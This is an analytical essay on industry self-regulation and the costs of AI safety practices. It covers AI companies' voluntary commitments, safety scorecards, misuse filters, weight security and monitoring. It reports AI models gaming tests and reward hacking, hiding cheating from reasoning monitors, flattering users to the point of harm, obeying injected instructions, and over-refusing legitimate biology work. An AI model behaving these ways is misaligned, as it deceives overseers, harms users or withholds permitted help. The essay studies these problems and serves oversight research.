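In 2009 several large providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The share of the danger that screening prevents could be smaller, because a customer whom one provider refuses can try another. A few providers that don't screen could therefore undo much of the good the others do. Pollution is different, because a factory that installs a filter helps its neighbors whatever other factories do.

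Members' screening isn't always reliable either. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. The test shows that determined buyers could get past the checks, but it didn't measure how many careless or poorly informed buyers the checks stop.

American policy on nucleic acid screening has moved back and forth between voluntary and mandatory. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into a standard, to revised guidance in 2023 and then to a condition of federal funding. The White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) in response to an executive order on artificial intelligence. The framework required researchers with federal life-science money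 to buy only from providers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The condition bound providers only indirectly, by giving the government the influence of a large customer. A provider that didn't screen would lose the business of federally funded laboratories, but it could still sell to privately funded buyers, including anyone trying to avoid attention. Providers also vouched for their own compliance. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, blames this for "dangerous gaps." The group wants outsiders to test whether the screening works.

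In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, leaving its future uncertain. In June 2026, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported an open letter in which scientists, security experts and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require providers to screen their orders and customers, but the European Parliament and the member governments must adopt it before it has any force.

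Providers that already screen have a commercial reason to support such laws. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would help them by shutting careless competitors out of the world's largest market. The exact rules call for caution, since established firms could ask for requirements that small ones can't afford. But a mandate brings the industry's interest closer to the public's than a voluntary code does, under which only the careful firms pay for screening.

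### Alcohol marketing codes

A marketing code restricts the advertising a company uses to win customers. An alcohol producer that stops advertising to teenagers may lose sales now and customers later, while its competitors gain from any advertisement it withdraws. The harm from such advertising falls partly on young drinkers, who are a kind of customer, and partly on people whom drinkers injure.

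American alcohol producers promise not to advertise where people under the legal drinking age make up more than a set share of the audience, which was 30 percent in 2010. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* examined advertisements on programs popular with young people in 25 large markets that year. Almost a quarter reached local audiences above the limit, though the share across all programs was probably lower. Some of these breaches may have been accidental, because a company that buys time on a national program may not know who watches it in each city.

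The limit itself was at least as important as the breaches. If producers had removed every advertisement above the 30 percent limit without replacing it, young people's exposure on these programs would have fallen by only a third. A 15 percent limit, which the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine had recommended, would have cut it by 54 percent.

According to *Harmful Marketing*, the limit on the share of an alcohol advertisement's audience that can be under 21 has since become 28.4 percent, and no independent body monitors or enforces it. Roughly the same share of Americans are under 21, so producers can advertise to audiences with as high a proportion of young people as the general population. The article contrasts this with tobacco, where limits on marketing to the young came from a legal settlement with the states, and a state can sue a cigarette company for breaking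 the settlement.

The evidence from the internet is similar. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* found five studies that compared online advertising with the industry's codes. In one, 82 percent of alcohol brands' Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline, for example by promoting irresponsible drinking. The sample was small, and the advertisements were judged by researchers rather than the industry's own panels, which might have been more lenient. Other studies found brands that linked drinking to social and sexual success or to the risky behavior that appeals to young people. These studies measure breaches, so they don't show how much more the companies might have advertised without a code.

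More outside involvement in an industry code doesn't necessarily bring penalties for breaking it. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* describes Australia's alcohol marketing code, which has a complaints panel and a service that reviews advertisements before they appear. The code's six-member management committee has a government representative and, since 2015, an independent chair, but the alcohol and advertising industries hold the other four seats. A company that breaks the code faces no fine or legal sanction.

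The alcohol industry often argues that its own marketing codes work at least as well as regulation. The systematic review *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?* compared the industry's arguments with published research and found strong evidence against this one. The codes' failure is unsurprising, because following them means giving up sales, and the industry that writes them has no reason to punish a member for selling more.

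### The cases compared

| Case | Who bore the harm | Who could see the safety level | Who could punish | What stood behind the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Owners, other reactor owners and neighbors | INPO, rival executives, the insurer and the NRC | Rivals through peer pressure, the insurer through premiums, the NRC through closure | A regulator that could shut plants, though it proposed fewer inspections in 2026 |
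| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crews, then airlines and Boeing's owners | Some Boeing employees, while the FAA had incomplete information | The FAA, courts and airlines, mostly after the crashes | A regulator that relied on the manufacturer's own staff |
| Private food standards | Shoppers | Buyers with good inspectors | Supermarkets and manufacturers, by refusing to buy | Food-safety law and the risk of lawsuits |
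| DNA screening | Mostly strangers | Providers, and outsiders who tested them | Federally funded buyers, under the 2024 framework | Funding rules under revision in the US and a proposed law in the EU |
| Alcohol marketing codes | Young people and those whom drinkers injure | Anyone who studied the advertisements and their audiences | Nobody with a strong penalty | A distant threat of regulation |

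## Scorecards of AI companies' voluntary commitments

In 2023 AI companies began making safety promises directly to governments. The White House collected the first set but appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them. Outside researchers have tried to check, mostly using what the companies publish about themselves.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behavior) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They promised to guard unreleased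 model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed just behind the leaders had made no commitment about its next model. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version specified how much red-teaming was enough.

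In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Samsung, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 in all. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains what the company will do if a model reaches one. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold. A company can publish a framework at little cost, but it could lose most of its revenue by giving up a model.

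### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect threats from its own staff. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point on a question only if they found evidence that it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

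Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. They call this substantial agreement. However, slightly over half of the final answers were yes, and two people answering yes at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. The whole team then discussed each disputed answer and settled on one. Each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's score, so small differences between companies mean little.

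The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Splitting the published scores by membership gives these averages:

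| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
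| Security of model weights | 23% | 44% | 10% |

The paper also gives a lower average for weight security, 17 percent. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero on weight security in the text but meets all three indicators in the detailed table. The overall average of 53.3 percent fits the detailed table, so 22.9 percent is probably the intended figure, though weight security ranks last with either one.

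The gap between members and non-members doesn't show that the Forum made anyone safer, because its six members were also six of the first seven companies to sign the commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, but one company isn't enough to separate the effect of joining the Forum from that of signing early. Membership earned most members a point directly, because one question is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, but that accounts for at most 3 of the 34 percentage points.

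Self-selection is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already matched the commitments more closely. Forum members also include the companies with the best-known models, which have the most to lose if the public turns against AI. Large chemical companies such as Dow sustained Responsible Care for a similar reason.

### Whether the scores follow commercial interest

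If companies mainly keep the commitments that benefit them commercially, we would expect them to publish what helps them sell and leave out what doesn't. Public reporting is a fairly good test of this, because a company can answer all seven questions about it in one document. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues think the market clearly rewards, but only five reported safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may not have done any, which would also fit this explanation.

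Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Nine shared information with other companies. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. Such tests mostly protect the public, and they can delay a product or give regulators a reason to act.

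A company that guards its weights well may still score low on weight security because it prefers not to tell thieves how it does so. The low scores therefore don't necessarily contradict this explanation, even though models are expensive to make and their owners have reason to protect them from theft. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more. Some signatories also had few weights to protect. Several largely don't develop models, and Meta, which scored zero, was then letting anyone download the weights of its main models.

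Secrecy can't explain the low scores for rewarding people who report flaws, because a reward works only if outsiders know about it. The low average is therefore better evidence against the commercial explanation, but Forum members scored 75 percent and the other companies 10 percent. All six members had added their AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also got the point for separate bounties or contests covering weaknesses such as unsafe behavior. The reason may be commercial, since an ordinary security flaw can cost a company money, while a report that its model gives dangerous advice may mostly bring bad publicity. Six companies are too few to test this. Wang and colleagues also cite research finding that company policies discourage outside researchers, who may fear being sued.

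Watermarking is another exception. It mostly protects people who might mistake a fake recording for a real one, yet the eight companies with audio or image models scored 84 percent on it. Low cost may be the reason. Six of the eight help run the body that maintains a common industry standard for labeling content, so they can adopt an existing method that their rivals are adopting too.

The scores fit reasonably well with the idea that companies do best on promises that serve their commercial interests. They also fit a simpler explanation, that companies do best on promises that are easy to document. Reporting a model's capabilities is both profitable and easy to document, so its perfect score is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

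### What the scores leave out

A company can earn points without doing anything. Eight of the 16 companies had no audio or image model, yet all eight received full marks for watermarking, which added 13 percentage points to each one's score. Without the watermarking questions, the average for all 16 falls from 53 to 47 percent.

The scores can also be too generous to companies that do have the relevant product, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation. In other cases, Wang and colleagues applied a stricter standard than the companies did. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program as proof that it had kept its promise,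 but got no point because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems. Companies also got no points for good work they didn't publish.

The scorecard also has no baseline, so it can't measure how much companies did because of their commitments. Developers would probably have advertised their models' capabilities without any promise to the White House, for example. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept them all.

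### Scoring the Seoul promises

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and treats this as an expansion of the industry's commitments.

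*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, say this may be natural in a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell afterward whether it kept its word. In the repeated-game model, such vagueness lowers the chance of detecting a broken commitment.

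The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the Seoul signatories, five of which had published a safety framework by June 2026. The other two, Z.ai and Mistral, had not done so two years after promising to. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, but Anthropic's status, and possibly Meta's, is based on the company's own answer to a survey. Four of the five companies with frameworks had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

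### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
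|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. This work mostly benefits people outside the company, which may be why every company did badly on it. But the experts also doubted that the main technical methods work, so some companies may have tried and failed.

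The grade changes since winter are less reliable than the differences between areas. OpenAI fell to a C with 2.28 grade points, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute still lists it as a C+ in one place in the text. The summer edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its conduct hadn't changed.

Part of the index measures whether companies cooperate with the institute or agree with its views. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. xAI didn't answer the survey this time, but the experts also found larger problems. They cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children on a large scale, and they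 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The experts could sometimes compare a policy with what the company did. Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former insider from criticizing it. Wang and colleagues' method would have missed this.

### Practices that rose and fell by late 2026

Some practices had become more common or more thorough since Wang and colleagues' cutoff. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after it did more safety evaluations and published a more detailed framework. Its bug bounties also covered some catastrophic risks. In 2025, Frontier Model Forum members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum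 announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but didn't say who had shared what. Companies probably have a commercial reason to do much of this sharing, because information about flaws and attempted break-ins helps each of them protect its own models.

The law may explain part of the progress. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anthropic has a procedure for meeting such deadlines, while OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. As more of these duties become law, a good score will be weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises.

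Other practices remained rare. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm, for the flagship model that the index examined. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time. The index couldn't grade how well companies protect model weights, because they disclose so little about it.

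Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. That fits the promises to pause, but not bug bounties or information sharing between companies, which have continued or grown.

General openness about models appears to have fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, was still the latest edition in October 2026. It gave companies an average of 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Companies disclosed less about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. But the fall may partly reflect changes to the index. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58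 para 40 pontos* (2026), the researchers had added new questions and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. If ten companies averaged 58 in both years and five newcomers averaging 20 joined in the second, the overall average would fall to about 45 without any company becoming less open.

The ranking is more informative than the average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image developer Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the exact middle. The researchers suggest that these companies share a reason to avoid a low score but gain too little from a high one to compete for it. Firms in an industry with a shared reputation behave similarly, each doing enough to avoid embarrassing the group. IBM sells mostly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation than the public does. Yet IBM had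 scored only 53 percent on the White House commitments, far behind OpenAI, so a company's rank depends heavily on which disclosures a scorecard counts.

A newer kind of scorecard tests the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one that the startup Gray Swan launched in late 2026, with 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Another measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, obeying them 2.3 percent of the time, while an open model from Nvidia obeyed them 94.3 percent of the time. A single grade for each company would have hidden that different Google models had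 one of the worst results on the first benchmark and the best on the second.

Both faults hurt paying customers, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them, and the best results show that they can. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which mainly protect people who aren't customers, weakened when testers persisted.

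## Costs and returns of particular AI safety practices

Scorecards record which safety practices companies disclose, but not which ones they would keep if nobody were grading them. Whether a company would keep a practice depends partly on what it costs and what it earns. Some practices make a model easier to sell, while others are expensive and mostly protect people who have never used the model.

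### The safety tax

The safety tax on a developer can take the form of money, time or lost performance. A filter that checks every request uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests, which annoys customers. The developer also has to pay testers and security engineers, and it earns nothing from a model while their work delays its release.

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of access to a model each year and spends $4 billion running it. A filter that adds 5 percent to the running cost and drives away 0.5 percent of sales would cost the developer about $250 million a year. If the filter also reassures enough buyers to bring in $300 million of extra profit, the developer is better off with it, which makes it an aligned measure. If no buyer cares, the developer loses the whole $250 million, however much harm the filter prevents. Outsiders can sometimes find figures for refusals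 and computing costs, but they usually have to infer the effect on sales.

### Following instructions and finishing tasks honestly

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write good answers and to rank the model's answers. They then trained the model to give answers that people would rank highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

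People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax," but they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text.

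Training models to follow instructions using human feedback had a negative safety tax, meaning that it made them more useful rather than less. Users notice immediately when a model ignores a request, so developers needed no outside pressure to adopt the method. But it mainly protects users, rather than people whom users might harm. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be offensive, it was more offensive than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

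Customers also suffer when a model fakes success. A model that writes software may tamper with the tests that check its work, or write code that passes them without solving the problem, and then report that it has finished. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised them as 65 percent less likely than their predecessor to take such shortcuts on tasks prone to them, presumably because it thought buyers would care. Yet Gray Swan's tracker still showed wide gaps between models in late 2026, so competition hadn't made every developer fix the problem.

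Trout makes a similar argument about models that invent facts. Unreliability keeps banks from using AI in their core business, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. He concludes that spending on safety is often hard to separate from spending on quality. But developers have this commercial incentive only as long as customers can find the faults. If training removes the obvious shortcuts and leaves the well-hidden ones, customers will be satisfied with a model that is still dishonest.

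### When users prefer the worse model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and acknowledged that such behavior could endanger users' mental health.

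OpenAI had some warning before it launched the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off," though OpenAI had asked them about tone and style, not specifically about flattery. The company launched it anyway because users had liked it in A/B tests, which give different users different versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said users of the flattering version were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to keep the conversation going.

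OpenAI attributed its model's flattery to too much training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training on people's preferences, which OpenAI also used for InstructGPT, improves a model when people can recognize a better answer, but flattered users may not recognize flattery as a fault.

Markets usually do most to prevent accidents that hurt customers, but here the customers rewarded the fault. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may be among its most frequent users. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. We can't tell from these cases how much harm the April update did, because worrying conversations had reached OpenAI's chief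 executive by March. Some crises would also have happened anyway, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Whether a safety measure helps or hurts sales can depend on the period over which the company measures them. Suppose a chatbot's flattery raises daily visits by 2 percent within a week but drives away 3 percent of subscribers over the following year. A two-week test would record only the gain. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that public embarrassment can correct a fault that users recognize and complain about, but a milder form of flattery might have passed the same tests and stayed in the product.

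### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, so the developer has a commercial reason to guard the weights even though customers don't notice good security. The strength of that reason depends on who the thief is.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five levels of security by the attack that each should withstand:

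| Level | Attackers | Budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | State hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

A business rival would probably be no more dangerous than the attackers at level 3, since a company caught stealing could face legal action and lose customers. The most capable states risk less if they are caught, and they can spend far more. The RAND researchers thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

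Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to its developer, and a $50 million security program lowers the chance of losing it to criminals or rivals by 5 percentage points. The program saves $100 million on average, so it pays for itself. Suppose that protection against states costs another $500 million and lowers the chance of theft by a state by 10 percentage points. A foreign intelligence agency wouldn't compete for the developer's customers, so the theft might cost the developer only $500 million. The private return is then $50 million, a tenth of the cost. If the agency used the model to attack hospitals and power grids in other countries, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

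A model's weights lose their commercial value quickly. Once a developer has released a better model, the theft of the old one would hurt it less, but the old one may still be good enough for a thief who wants to attack a power grid.

The stricter security that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 is consistent with this reasoning, since it was meant to stop most criminals but not state programs that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic gave a different reason for this limit, saying that the models covered wouldn't add much to what such states could already do. That reason gets weaker as models improve. Outsiders can't tell which of the five security levels any developer has reached.

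### Misuse filters

Misuse filters, also called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. They mostly protect third parties, such as the possible victims of a biological weapon. Customers notice when a filter blocks a harmless question, but not when it misses a dangerous one.

The computing cost has fallen a great deal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first filters of this type increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says the added computing cost and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

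The first improvement was a single filter that read each answer together with the question. It caught more but used about 50 percent more computing power than the old system. The next step put a less demanding filter in front of it, so that only about a tenth of the traffic reached the original filter. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4. The last step added simple detectors that reuse calculations the main model has already made. The finished system used less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single filter.

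If the two papers' figures are comparable, the overhead fell from about 24 percent to about 1 percent. For the developer that spends $4 billion a year running its model, this would cut the annual overhead from about $950 million to less than $40 million. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so wrongful refusals would be rarer still. All of these figures come from measurements by the system developer's own staff.

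Cheaper filters don't guarantee fewer refusals, because the developer also chooses how much to block. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which answers most questions but passes flagged ones to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* repeats Anthropic's early estimate that the filters activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

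That average is not much use to a biologist. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports results from two outside testers. Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

In Anthropic's own tests, an August update cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Doctors and students benefited most. Fable 5 still didn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore couldn't use it for their work yet.

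*BioFirewall* (2026) includes an independent test of how three other Claude models respond to biological sequences, some of which code for toxins:

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The difference between Sonnet and Opus on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is too large for that. Sonnet refused almost six times as many legitimate requests without clearly being more cautious about dangerous ones. Haiku assessed every sequence and rejected only one, which was harmless. It let every toxin through, so a low rate of wrongful refusals doesn't by itself show that a filter is good.

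A filter can still pay for itself if the developer would otherwise have to keep the model off the market. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests hadn't ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. But a developer gets this return only if its own policy, the law or fear of a scandal would have stopped it from releasing the model without a filter.

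Governments can pressure companies to tighten their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government put export controls on the model in June, after learning of a way around its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks. To satisfy the government, it then added a stricter filter, which inconvenienced ordinary customers by flagging more harmless requests during routine programming.

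Developers have a steady commercial reason to reduce wrongful refusals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes work on blocking fewer legitimate requests, partly by considering how much the company trusts an account. If this work makes the filter more precise, it also makes people other than the customers safer. But a developer can also please customers by just blocking less, and customers couldn't easily tell whether the filter had become more precise or only more lenient.

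### Monitoring what agents do

A filter that looks at one exchange at a time can miss an attack split across many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5, so that automated systems could look for patterns across exchanges.

Monitoring protects the customer from stolen passwords and destructive agents, and it protects strangers from attacks launched from the customer's account. Customers like the first benefit, but many objected to the developer keeping their data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, enterprises generally understood the purpose, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* also describes customers put off by the policy.

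In September 2026 Anthropic announced a new design, developed with more than 100 customers, that lets a customer store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for misuse, but the customer's staff review whatever it flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

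This is the best example of commercial pressure improving a safety practice, because customers wanted monitoring they could control and the developer built it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that the 100 were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market.

The same pressure weakened the practice for a time. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 without data retention until the new system was ready, although it had argued that effective detection requires storing data. The new design may also protect customers better than it protects other people. A bank will want to investigate a thief who uses its account, but it may be less eager to investigate its own employees for misusing the model against someone else, and the design does not require anyone at Anthropic to review such misuse.

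Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict what a model does once it is in use, and finds that major providers already run the commercial technology behind fifteen of them. This suggests that many of these measures would add only a modest cost. But Ansari rates how available the technology is, not how well it works as a safeguard, and warns that it is ready only where the company deploying the model cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled.

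### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing, a monitor can spot a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

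Baker and colleagues also tried training a model not to write down thoughts about cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They therefore recommend that developers not train directly on the reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse or its reasoning isn't fit to show to users. They call these drawbacks a "monitorability tax."

The developer gets part of the benefit, because its engineers can find faults more easily when they can read the model's reasoning. Customers would rarely notice if the reasoning became unreadable, as long as the answers stayed good. If a rival found that unreadable reasoning was cheaper or more accurate, a developer that kept its model's reasoning readable would lose sales, and the harm it prevented might never become visible. It is also hard to say how ready the method is for outsiders to rely on. Ansari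 includes it among the twenty mechanisms, but a second researcher who checked some of the ratings rated it one step less ready.

### Restricted release of models with strong cyber skills

A model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair or exploit them. One such model has two versions, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing.

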